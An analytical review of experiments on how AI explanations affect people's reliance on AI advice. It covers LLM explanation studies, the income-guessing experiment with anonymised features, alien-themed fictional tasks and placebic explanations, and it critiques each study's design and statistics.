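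In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to agree with a language model both when it was right and when it was wrong. In the experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from the model, which was right half the time by design. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. With sources, it raised agreement with right answers from 73.4% to 79.9% and with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

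One can use these figures to estimate what the same explanations would have done if the AI had been right more or less often, assuming that people would have reacted to right and wrong answers in the same way:

| Share of AI answers that are right | Effect of explanation on accuracy, no sources | Effect of explanation on accuracy, with sources |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.5 points | −5.7 points |
| 50% (the actual experiment) | +3.2 points | −1.1 points |
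| 80% | +7.9 points | +3.5 points |

The assumption is rough, since people may notice how good an AI is and adjust, although participants in this experiment received no feedback. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. People found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. Still, the sign of the result depends heavily on a number the experimenter chose.

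### Matching the AI to the person

Early experiments on explanations mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight in which people did better with explained advice than alone, but the AI alone would have done better still in all eight. In one experiment on fake reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, which scored 87.0%. With a gap that wide, almost anything that makes people follow the AI will appear to help them.

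Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer LSAT questions, and kept about 100 for each version of the display. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants earned a bonus for high scores, but those judging reviews could not earn it by copying the AI.

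In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence made more accurate decisions than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted the words behind the answer.

In the matched design, *a* and *h* are equal, so under the formula for blind following, a change in *p* has no effect on accuracy. An explanation that only makes people more compliant should therefore leave accuracy unchanged. Bansal and colleagues found signs of such compliance when they separated the cases by whether the AI was right. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

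On book reviews, by contrast, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors there were on texts that people judged correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and became more careful. This fits the view that explanations are safer when people can already recognise the correct answer, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

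### Three routes to the same gain

A rise in accuracy could come from better recognition of errors or from learning from the predictions, the two explanations that Chacha Chen and colleagues distinguish. It could also come from compliance. Accuracy data alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

The person who is right 60% of the time illustrates all three. She starts by following an 80% accurate AI in half of their disagreements, and an explanation then raises her final accuracy from 70% to 76%. The explanation may have made her more compliant, so she follows the AI in 80% of disagreements. It may have helped her recognise errors, so she never follows the AI when it is wrong but otherwise behaves as before. Or she may have learned about incomes from what she saw, so she would now be right 72% of the time on her own. The last column shows what her final accuracy would be if the same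 change had occurred with an AI that is right only half the time.

| What changed | Right on her own | Overrides right advice (*c*) | Overrides wrong advice (*w*) | Final accuracy, AI 80% right | Final accuracy, AI 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no explanation) | 60% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 70% | 55% |
| More compliance | 60% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 76% | 52% |
| Better recognition of errors | 60% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 76% | 70% |
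| Learning about the task | 72% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 76% | 61% |

The values of *c* and *w* are for the 80% accurate AI. Compliance is easy to spot because both values fall together. Recognition and learning are harder to separate, since someone who knows more about incomes will also choose her overrides better. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to know what the participant would have answered without the AI, for instance by recording a first answer before the prediction appears. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the loss differently, into a part from following the AI too often or too rarely and a part from failing to tell cases apart.

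In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. The paper counts these gains as more appropriate reliance. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether people got better at distinguishing right advice from wrong or just followed the AI more often.

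Accuracy can improve even when people catch no more of the AI's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and another person settles any disagreement. Although this procedure filtered out no more of the AI's incorrect decisions, it was more accurate because it accepted more of the correct ones, which people tend to reject once they have formed their own view.

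By contrast, compliance alone cannot explain the gain in accuracy in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. People followed its correct answers 89.2% of the time when they saw written reasons from a language model, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the prediction. With the reasons, they also found the correct answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%), whereas compliance alone would have made them worse at this. Of the 24-point gain in accuracy, 16 points came from following right advice and 8 from correcting wrong advice. People may have spotted flaws in the AI's argument, or the argument may have helped them work through the question, which would be closer to learning.

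*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* provides a clearer case of recognition. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations, and several participants described checking the arithmetic. The contradictions arose by accident and only on certain questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Still, an average over all wrong answers mixes explanations that revealed the AI's errors with those that made its errors more convincing.

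### Showing the prediction first

In their puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues revealed the prediction and the explanation one at a time, so they could measure the effect of each. The whole gain in accuracy, about 12 points, came with the prediction. The explanation raised confidence (*p* = 0.010) but not accuracy (*p* = 0.960). If they had instead compared people without AI with people who saw both at once, they would have found the same gain and could have credited the explanation with it.

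In this study, overall accuracy does not seem to have stayed flat because large opposite effects cancelled out. Across 206 trials, accuracy stayed at 33.7% after the explanation when the AI was wrong, and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when the AI was right. Because the study had only 27 participants, Cohen and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the explanation had similar effects in both cases.

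One limitation of the design is that participants had already answered twice before they saw the explanation. People who see a prediction and its explanation together might use the explanation to decide whether to accept the prediction. The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the 76% accuracy that participants had been told about was a combined figure for two models, and the language model that wrote half of the explanations had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles.

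### When people beat the AI

If a person follows the AI blindly, the expected accuracy of her final decisions always lies between her accuracy alone and the AI's. Complementary performance, meaning accuracy higher than both, still doesn't prove that she can recognise the AI's errors, because she may only know when she is guessing and follow the AI in those cases.

Suppose a person is certain of the answer, and right, in 20% of cases and tosses a coin in the rest, which gives her 60% accuracy alone. If she instead follows the AI whenever she is unsure, and the AI is right in 80% of those cases, she reaches 84%, which is higher than she or the AI would score alone, without judging any of the AI's advice. An explanation that nudged her towards this strategy would produce complementary performance even if its content were meaningless.

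People do behave somewhat like this. In the puzzle study, participants adopted a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time when their own confidence was at its lowest and 35.9% when it was at its highest. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 13% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they went with the AI when they could not decide. Of the 138 who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used them to read faster.

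Luck can also produce complementary performance when there are few cases. If an AI is right on six of ten cases and a person overrides it on one at random, she has a 40% chance of correcting an error and beating the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that even over 100 cases, someone who follows 95% of a 60% accurate AI's advice and cannot tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice will beat it 31.4% of the time. Averaging over many participants removes most of this luck, so luck is mainly a reason to distrust claims about individuals or very small groups.

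### The case for measuring accuracy

If experimenters assign people to the two displays at random, the difference in final accuracy is a valid estimate of the explanation's total effect, through every route, on those people, with those cases and that AI. A hospital that has already bought an AI and must choose between two displays for its doctors needs exactly this estimate. If the doctors miss fewer tumours because a chart leads them to follow a good model, the patients are better off regardless of what the doctors understood.

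Bansal and colleagues give further reasons for measuring accuracy directly. Better decisions are one of the main benefits that supporters of explanations promise, and the explanation that does best on a substitute test, such as asking people to guess the model's output, may not lead to the best decisions. People's own opinions can also be misleading. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by an expert and adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and its confidence, but the explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate.

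However, the hospital's number may no longer hold when the supplier updates the model or the hospital starts to see different patients. In the table of three routes, the same 76% accuracy falls to between 52% and 70% with a weaker AI, depending on the route. A deployer should also compare the result with the accuracy of the AI alone. If an explanation works only through compliance, accuracy with an 80% accurate AI can reach at most 80%, which the AI would achieve without the person. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, Bansal and colleagues worry that explanations may merely soothe doctors into agreeing with the AI.

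Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A lender may lose far more on a loan that defaults than on a good applicant it turns away. Schoeffer and colleagues show that their analysis also works with scores that penalise following wrong advice more heavily than overriding right advice. An explanation that makes people follow advice more often can worsen such a score even while it raises their accuracy.

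## The income experiment with named and anonymous features

Chacha Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuitions in an experiment on guessing incomes. They hid the feature names from one group to remove its intuitions, measured intuitions in another group, and varied whether the AI's advice matched those intuitions. They recorded how often people agreed with the AI instead of how accurate they were, because their hypotheses were about agreement. They had also invented the profiles, so there were no real incomes to check the answers against.

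### Eight cases and an invented AI

The participants were 242 adults in the US, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each judged whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person's profile had two features, education and age. The screen also showed the AI's prediction and highlighted one feature as the key to that prediction, which is about the simplest form of feature attribution.

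Chacha Chen and colleagues chose every prediction and highlight in advance instead of using an AI. This method, in which researchers play the part of the machine, is called Wizard of Oz. It let them show combinations that a trained model would rarely produce, such as a prediction of low income explained by a master's degree.

The 136 people in the regular group saw, for example, a 25-year-old with a master's degree. The 106 people in the anonymous group saw the same profile as 0.85 on "feature A" and 0.13 on "feature B". They read that a neural network had combined many factors into these two features, so they could not tell that A stood for education and B for age. Both groups read that about half of the people earned more than $50,000, that the AI was not perfect, and that the explanation would hopefully help them identify its mistakes.

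Chacha Chen and colleagues assumed that most people hold two intuitions about income: education matters more than age (the relevance intuition), and income rises with both (the mechanism intuition). Before seeing the first profile, the regular group answered questions about how education and age each relate to income, which of the two is more indicative, and how confident they were in that choice. Only 70 of the 136 gave answers that matched both intuitions.

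The experiment used profiles of people aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree and people aged 46 to 49 with only a middle-school education. For both groups, education and age suggest different incomes, so a participant's answer depends on which feature they consider more important. Someone with both intuitions goes by education and expects the young graduates to earn more than $50,000 and the older people to earn less.

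| Case | Profile | Prediction | Highlighted feature | Fits relevance intuition | Fits mechanism intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Young, master's | Above $50,000 | Education | Yes | Yes |
| B | Older, middle school | Below $50,000 | Education | Yes | Yes |
| C | Young, master's | Below $50,000 | Age | No | Yes |
| D | Older, middle school | Above $50,000 | Age | No | Yes |
| E | Young, master's | Below $50,000 | Education | Yes | No |
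| F | Older, middle school | Above $50,000 | Education | Yes | No |
| G | Young, master's | Above $50,000 | Age | No | No |
| H | Older, middle school | Below $50,000 | Age | No | No |

In case C, the AI predicts a low income because the person is young. This fits the mechanism intuition, since young people tend to earn less, but it relies on the less important feature. In case G, the AI predicts a high income because the person is young, which relies on the less important feature and also contradicts the mechanism intuition. Every participant saw all eight cases in random order, and the ages varied slightly between cases.

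### Agreement with and without names

The anonymous group agreed with 70.64% of the predictions and the regular group with 54.32% (*p* < 0.001). Chacha Chen and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions over-rely on AI.

They then compared cases within the regular group, using only the 70 people who held both intuitions. Each pair of cases received 140 answers from them:

| Cases | Prediction is what the intuitions suggest | Highlighted feature | Answers that agreed with the AI |
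|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Education | 127 of 140 (90.71%) |
| G and H | Yes | Age | 117 of 140 (83.57%) |
| C and D | No | Age | 35 of 140 (25.00%) |
| E and F | No | Education | 31 of 140 (22.14%) |

All three differences from A and B are statistically significant, but we can learn little about explanations from two of them, because the AI's prediction in cases C to F differs from its prediction in A and B. A participant who ignored the highlights and always went by education would agree with the AI in every A and B case and in none of the other four. Chacha Chen and colleagues point this out and say that these two comparisons cannot establish an effect of the explanation.

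Cases G and H have the same kinds of profile and the same predictions as A and B and differ only in the highlighted feature, so comparing the two pairs isolates the effect of the explanation. Highlighting age instead of education lowered agreement by 10 answers out of 140 (*p* = 0.017). Agreement fell from 60 to 52 out of 70 for the young graduates and from 67 to 65 out of 70 for the older people. By comparison, agreement was 92 answers lower in C and D than in A and B, and 96 lower in E and F.

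Those larger differences in agreement arose because the AI's prediction changed while these 70 participants mostly kept to the answer their intuitions suggested. They gave the intuitive answer in 244 of 280 cases (87%) when the AI supported it and in 214 of 280 (76%) when the AI contradicted it. Reversing the prediction thus changed about 11 answers in 100, while changing the highlight from education to age, when the prediction was plausible, changed about seven.

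### Why an odd highlight changed some answers

Chacha Chen and colleagues argue that A and B can differ from G and H only if people use their intuitions to judge whether the model is wrong. For example, a participant sees the model predict a high income because a person is young, finds the reasoning backwards, and rejects the prediction.

People can question an AI's reasons even when they accept its answer. In a think-aloud comment recorded by Valerie Chen and colleagues, one participant who had reached the same prediction as the AI said of the weight its explanation gave to age, "I agree that it is important, but I'm surprised by the magnitude."

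However, the highlight could also have changed answers without participants judging the model. Suppose a participant is unsure about a 24-year-old with a master's degree. If the screen highlights "24", she may think harder about how little people earn at that age and answer "below". The highlight would then have changed her answer by drawing her attention to age, and she may never have considered the AI's reasoning. Another participant in the think-aloud study combined education, age and profession into a "career stage", which could easily weigh against a high income for a recent graduate. An effect of attention would fit the results, since the young graduates were the less certain cases. The 70 participants gave the intuitive answer for them 75% of the time, compared with 89% for the older people.

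The remaining cases don't help to choose between the two accounts. C and D have the same profiles and predictions as E and F, so comparing the two pairs also isolates the effect of the explanation, although Chacha Chen and colleagues did not test this difference. Agreement was 35 out of 140 when the AI highlighted age and 31 when it highlighted education. If highlights merely draw attention, highlighting age should raise agreement here, because a young person's age supports a prediction of low income. It should also raise agreement if people check whether the highlighted feature supports the prediction. The difference of four answers is also too small to support a conclusion.

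The two comparisons also leave unclear which intuition mattered, because the explanation fits both intuitions in A and B and neither in G and H. In the other four cases it fits only one.

Participants also never saw a prediction without a highlight, so the 10-answer difference could mean that sensible explanations raised agreement, that odd ones lowered it, or both. Marusich and colleagues included a prediction-only condition and found that neutrally written reasons raised agreement above that baseline, but the effect tapered off when the reasons became extremely persuasive. Plausible explanations can therefore increase agreement, at least when written in sentences.

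### What hiding the names removed

Anonymising features is an easy way to remove intuitions, because only the labels change and both groups can judge the same cases with the same predictions and explanations. It works best for tables of data, since people can understand a word in a review or a shape in a photograph without a label. The anonymous group still knew that the task was about income, however, and may have assumed that high numbers go with high incomes.

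The data suggest that they did. The paper's appendix lists an agreement figure for each case in the anonymous group, but these figures average 45%, while overall agreement was 70.64%. They are almost certainly standard deviations printed under the wrong heading. For cases A to H, they match the standard deviations for 84, 76, 83, 86, 71, 66, 67 and 66 agreements out of 106, which average 70.64%.

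On these counts, agreement was 75% in cases A and B and 80% in cases C and D. In all four cases, the highlighted number pointed the same way as the prediction (high for "above", low for "below"). Agreement was only 65% in cases E and F and 63% in cases G and H, where the highlighted number pointed the other way. Agreement was almost the same whichever feature the AI highlighted (70% for feature A and 71% for feature B).

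Hiding the feature names therefore seems to have removed the relevance intuition but left a crude version of the mechanism intuition. Chacha Chen and colleagues cautiously expected participants to have limited intuitions, "especially on relevance".

These counts also weaken the main finding about explanations. The difference between the pair A and B and the pair G and H was 13 percentage points in the anonymous group and seven among the 70 people in the regular group, who knew what the features were. Because the effect appeared even when people didn't know that the features included education and age, it isn't evidence that they were applying knowledge of either. The smaller difference in the regular group might still come from beliefs about income, but a general sense that high numbers go with high predictions would be enough to produce it.

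Experimenters could cancel out the average effect of this expectation by reversing each feature's scale for half of the participants, so that 0.85 sometimes means little education. The assumption that high numbers mean high incomes would then be as likely to mislead participants as to help them.

### Reading the 16-point difference

Agreement in the regular group was close to 50% because of how Chacha Chen and colleagues chose the cases. Each kind of profile appears four times, twice with each prediction. Anyone who ignores the AI and always gives the same answer for the same kind of profile will match exactly four of the eight predictions, whatever they believe about income. The 70 people with both intuitions agreed with 55% of predictions, and the published averages imply 53% for the other 66.

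This balance makes overall agreement a good measure of how much the predictions influenced people. Agreement would have been about 50% if everyone had ignored the AI and 100% if everyone had copied it. Doubling the excess over 50% gives the amount by which reversing a prediction changed the answers. This was about 9 percentage points in the regular group and 41 in the anonymous group, so people who did not know what the features meant relied on the AI far more.

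But the balance also means that the raw percentages do not carry over to real models, most of whose predictions look plausible. If 80% of the predictions had matched the intuitions, and participants had treated each kind of case as they did in the experiment, agreement would have been about 74% among the 70 people with both intuitions and about 70% in the anonymous group. The people with both intuitions would have agreed with the AI more often, even though its predictions influenced them less.

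Unlike the other group, the regular group saw the feature names and also answered questions about education and income beforehand. These participants had just stated that education matters more than age, so they may have felt bound to answer accordingly, or simply had the idea fresh in their minds. A third group with named features and no questions would have shown how much the questions affected the answers.

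The instructions differed too. The anonymous group read that a neural network had turned many factors into the two numbers, which may have made the AI sound more sophisticated and their own judgement seem less useful. The regular group also saw an AI that was apparently wrong half the time, so they may have come to distrust it over the eight cases. This distrust would be a real effect of having intuitions, but its size would depend on how many absurd predictions the experimenters included.

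### Was it overreliance?

No decision in this experiment was right or wrong, so following the AI could not make one worse. When Chacha Chen and colleagues say that people who lack intuitions "over-rely" on the AI, they are interpreting these people's high agreement with it. According to their own theory, a person who knows nothing about a task does best to follow the AI.

By that standard, the anonymous group followed the AI too little, rejecting 249 of 848 predictions. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling participants to expect mistakes and use the explanation to look for them.

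The missing answers also limit what the regular group's results can show. Participants who rejected a prediction of high income for a 47-year-old with a middle-school education were following a sensible rule, but in real data some people with that profile do earn more than $50,000. Whether the participants' intuitions helped them recognise errors depends on how often such predictions are wrong, which invented profiles can't show.

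Chacha Chen and colleagues write that their results "do not directly substantiate our primary theorems", although they consider the results strong supporting evidence. They describe the experiment as a minimal demonstration that researchers can state their assumptions about intuitions and use them to predict when an explanation will matter. They also note that their framework leaves out psychological biases and the possibility that seeing a prediction changes a person's intuitions.

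A direct test of the second theorem would need a real model, real incomes and anonymous features, and would show explanations to only half the participants. According to the theorem, both halves would be equally accurate.

### Later experiments

There seems to be no direct replication, but two later studies reuse parts of the design. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) also changed explanations while keeping predictions the same. It used real models, and its four tasks were guessing incomes from seven features, predicting reoffending, detecting bias in texts, and detecting toxic content in texts.

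Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to predictions with various explanations. They trained a small neural network on these responses to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. They then searched for feature scores that would push people towards a chosen answer, while requiring the scores to add up in favour of the AI's actual prediction. In one version of the income task, the chosen answer was "above $50,000" for every man and "below $50,000" for every woman.

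New participants saw either these altered scores or ordinary ones from LIME or SHAP. The altered scores made people's decisions significantly less fair to the targeted groups. When Li and Yin instead altered the scores to help people, decisions improved significantly in most tasks. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

Explanations can therefore change decisions even when the predictions stay the same, including in cases much richer than two features and one highlight. The study does not show that explanations have this effect by fitting or contradicting people's intuitions, because Li and Yin inferred what persuades people from their behaviour and did not ask them in advance what they believed. They do cite an earlier experiment in which explanations that matched people's own reasoning made them agree with an AI more often.

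Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied conflicts between explanations and beliefs. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union used a model that estimated how likely newly unemployed people were to still be out of work a year later. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the model's risk score and its rating of low, medium or high. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important. All the counsellors could replace the model's rating with their own, and the researchers later compared the final ratings with the actual outcomes.

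Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature whose effect in the model conflicted with their own beliefs. Wan and colleagues suggest that the conflict drew the counsellors' attention to that feature and away from others that mattered. In the income experiment, explanations that contradicted people's intuitions made them reject a few more predictions, but the counsellors' results suggest that such conflicts don't necessarily help people catch errors.

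The evidence for this is weaker than in the income experiment, because Wan and colleagues randomised only six job centres. Also, a disputed feature appeared on the screen when it was important for that candidate rather than at random, and candidates with such features may already have been harder to judge.

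## Fictional and synthetic tasks

In the income experiment, people who saw the features labeled only "feature A" and "feature B" still knew that the task was about income, and they seem to have assumed that high numbers meant high incomes. Some researchers go further and invent the whole subject. In these fictional tasks, which are usually about aliens, they make up the rule that links inputs to correct answers, so no participant can know it in advance. Participants see the facts they need on the screen or learn them during the experiment.

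### Food and medicine for aliens

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines what makes an explanation hard to use. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Participants read that a machine-learning system had learned what each alien in a group liked to eat. In a simplified version of one question, under the rules, an alien who is calm on a sunny day wants vegetables and grains. Today is sunny, the alien is calm, and the proposed meal is carrots and rice. The participant finds the rule that applies, looks up both foods in an on-screen dictionary, and answers that the meal would satisfy the alien.

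The dictionary lists which foods count as grains, spices and so on, so people who cook have no advantage. Each question is about a new alien, to discourage participants from carrying over what they learned from the last one. In a parallel version, participants match medicines to symptoms. Lage and colleagues invented drug names that begin with the first letter of the drug's class (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin are antibiotics), to make them about as easy to classify as foods.

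Participants answered three types of question. They predicted the system's recommendation (forward simulation), checked a recommendation against the rules, or judged whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the answer. Lage and colleagues wrote all the rules by hand and varied their length, the number of times each condition appeared, and the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. They ran six experiments with 150 people each, but analysed only the 367 of those 900 participants who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long. They measured accuracy, the time taken to reach a correct answer, and how easy participants found the explanation to use.

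| Added to the rules | Extra time with food | Extra time with medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One term in each line's outcome | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed people down most, and repeating conditions had no significant effect. Naming a concept in the rules and referring back to it, instead of spelling it out each time, also slowed people down, by 8 seconds with food and 13 with medicine. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed.

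Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one version, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both. Lage and colleagues take this as a sign that general principles for designing explanations may exist. But the two versions differ only in wording, and participants knew nothing about the aliens in either. The match suggests that the cover story made little difference, but it doesn't show whether a doctor would read rules about real patients the same way.

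An answer in these experiments is correct if it follows from the rules, so the system cannot be wrong. The experiments therefore measure how well people understand the model's decision boundary. Chacha Chen and colleagues state in their first theorem that an explanation can improve this understanding even for someone without task knowledge.

### The Alien Zoo

Participants in Lage and colleagues' task can see the rules, but researchers at Bielefeld University designed a game in which people have to discover a rule, and tested whether counterfactual explanations help. In *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), the participant is a zookeeper with a pack of 20 creatures called shubs. In each of 12 rounds, she feeds them between zero and six leaves of each of five plants, which differ only in colour. A decision tree trained on invented data predicts how the pack will do on that diet, and the game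 adds or removes up to ten shubs accordingly.

After every second round, participants see a summary of their last two diets and the results. Participants in the counterfactual group also see, for each diet, an alternative that would have produced a better result.

In the first experiment, the pack did better with more leaves of plant 2, but only if the diet contained one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The second experiment dropped the condition on plant 5. Each experiment had 45 participants. After checks for attention and effort, 39 remained in the first and 43 in the second.

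With the harder rule, nobody in the group without counterfactuals had more than two shubs after the last round. The average pack in the counterfactual group was growing, and the difference between the groups was significant from round 9. With the easier rule, some people managed without counterfactuals, but the counterfactual group was ahead from round 5.

The researchers also asked participants which plants had mattered. After the harder game, people given counterfactuals classified an average of 3.0 of the five plants correctly, compared with 1.9 for people without them. After the easier game, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, although everyone given counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with only 57% of the others.

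The complete failure of the group without counterfactuals is probably partly due to the design of the game. Only 6 in 49 possible diets (12%) meet the conditions on both plant 4 and plant 5. The pack also cannot shrink below two shubs, and at that size a terrible diet and a nearly adequate one give the same result, so a participant without counterfactuals can't see that she is getting closer.

The game also makes the explanations unusually valuable. The model's prediction determines what happens to the shubs, so every counterfactual shows the participant a better answer to the task. In this respect, the counterfactuals are more like a display of similar people with their true incomes than a bar chart about the truck driver. A third group that saw good diets unrelated to their own choices would show whether the counterfactual form matters or whether any successful example would work as well.

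Other Alien Zoo results are less favourable to counterfactuals. In *For Better or Worse* (2023), people without explanations made 6.7 correct judgements out of 10 about which plants mattered. People who saw how they could have done better made 6.6, and people who saw how they could have done worse made 5.2.

### An alien clinic without an AI

Participants still bring their beliefs about AI to a fictional task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues removed every mention of AI from their experiment in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). Participants saw feature attributions for alien patients, which the screen presented as advice from an "alien researcher".

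The experiment tested a method called XAIsim2real, which uses simulated users to find out which explanations are worth testing on people. The simulated users were small decision trees. Nofshin and colleagues trained them on three tasks and gave real participants the same tasks in an alien clinic:

- forward simulation, in which participants diagnosed an alien as healthy or sick;
- counterfactual simulation, in which they judged whether an alien's risk score had gone up or down after one measurement changed;
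- forbidden features, in which they judged whether a doctor had used a trait that the doctor was not allowed to use, such as the alien's glow.

All four kinds of attribution were as faithful as possible to the function they explained. One had no other requirement, one also had to be sparse (few features with nonzero scores), one had to be robust (nearly the same scores for similar patients), and one had to be both. Each participant saw one kind, studied ten patients with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy, and then judged 30 new patients. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, and the median group had 10 participants.

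The simulated users had done better with one kind of explanation than another in 17 comparisons. Seven of these differences also appeared among the real participants, and none was reversed. When Nofshin and colleagues looked only at the better-performing half of each group, they found 13 of the differences. That analysis is relevant to users who work out how to use an explanation, but it leaves about five people per group and is weak evidence about the typical user.

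The clearest result came from the forbidden-features task, where purely faithful explanations were best. The doctor's decision often depended only slightly on the forbidden trait. A purely faithful explanation gave the trait a small score, such as 0.05, while an explanation that also had to be sparse or robust could hide the dependence.

In counterfactual simulation, participants did best with robust explanations, but many who had these explanations learned a good strategy from the ten training patients without using them. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that people found them easy to ignore because the explanations' scores never changed, and so paid more attention to the patients. An explanation can therefore improve performance in a fictional task without people learning anything from its content.

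### Familiar objects and unfamiliar problems

Some researchers use real-world subjects but ask questions few people can answer. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), participants classified flowers, mushrooms and cacti by invented rules. The researchers chose neutral outcomes: whether a flower has a scent, whether a mushroom is "tolerant", and whether a cactus grows slowly. If asked whether a plant was poisonous, participants might have answered "yes" whenever they were in doubt, because missing a poisonous plant seems worse than avoiding a harmless one.

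For each type of plant, participants studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without help. One group saw the full chain of reasoning. A second group saw explanations without the details that made no difference to the answer. A third group saw interchangeable details grouped together, such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat, and a fourth saw explanations with both changes.

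Grouping details made people more accurate than the full explanation did (*p* = 0.009), and people who saw explanations with some details grouped and others removed answered faster (*p* = 0.018). Removing details did not significantly improve accuracy. The type of plant made no detectable difference. Saribatur and colleagues report 99 participants, but the group sizes they give add up to 97 and range from 15 to 44, so the comparisons between groups are fairly imprecise.

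*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a real problem, the choice Americans have about when to start drawing their Social Security pension. Waiting brings larger monthly payments but leaves fewer years to receive them, and the rules for married couples complicate the choice. The 189 participants in the US chose starting ages for hypothetical people, knowing how long each would live. Very few participants described themselves as experts.

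They practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each one. One group received no explanation. Another received a real explanation, for example that the person in the scenario will live long and should therefore wait for larger payments. The last group received what Shymanski and colleagues call a placebic explanation, which sounds like an explanation but adds no information. For the same person, the placebic explanation was that starting at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people often accepted an empty excuse for a small inconvenience.

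A placebic (empty) explanation is a useful control because a real explanation not only provides information but also gives people something to read and the impression that someone has justified the answer. If a real explanation increases agreement no more than an empty one, its content is probably not the reason for the increase. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI.

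All three groups then faced ten new scenarios without help. On average, they missed the best age by 2.52 years after real explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebic ones. Real explanations were significantly better than placebic ones (*p* = 0.0025) but not significantly better than none (*p* = 0.073). Participants who had seen real explanations did, however, earn larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. People were about equally satisfied with the AI after real and placebic explanations, so a satisfaction questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in performance.

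Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that placebic explanations and no explanations led to equivalent errors. However, they counted any difference smaller than half a year as equivalent, and real explanations reduced error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. Placebic explanations could therefore have increased error by that same amount and still been judged equivalent to no explanation.

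### What participants still bring

People who know nothing about aliens still have expectations about numbers. Participants in the Alien Zoo might be expected to simply feed the shubs as much as possible, so the benefit of plant 2 stopped at five leaves, and anyone who chose six lost it. In the alien clinic, nine of the 156 participants based their decisions only on the largest or smallest measurements, and one described the strategy as "Looking at the highest number in measurement." These participants resemble the anonymous group in the income experiment.

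Names also trigger participants' existing beliefs. The alien patients had invented traits such as glow, but also a pulse rate, a temperature and brain activity. A participant may assume that a fast pulse is a bad sign, even in an alien. The cactus task of Saribatur and colleagues has a similar problem, because its invented rule that only short cacti grow slowly is roughly what people would guess. Mechanism intuitions remain even when a neutral outcome removes the fear of a serious mistake.

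People can bring more intuitions to an unfamiliar real problem than to a fictional one. Someone who has never studied Social Security can still believe that it's wise to claim benefits early, before the government changes the rules. Shymanski and colleagues asked people how much they knew about Social Security, which would not reveal a false belief of this kind.

Experimenters could check how much intuition remains by giving the test questions to a separate group without any training or explanations. If the group scores above chance, prior knowledge still helps people answer the questions. If it scores below chance, the invented rule probably contradicts something they believe.

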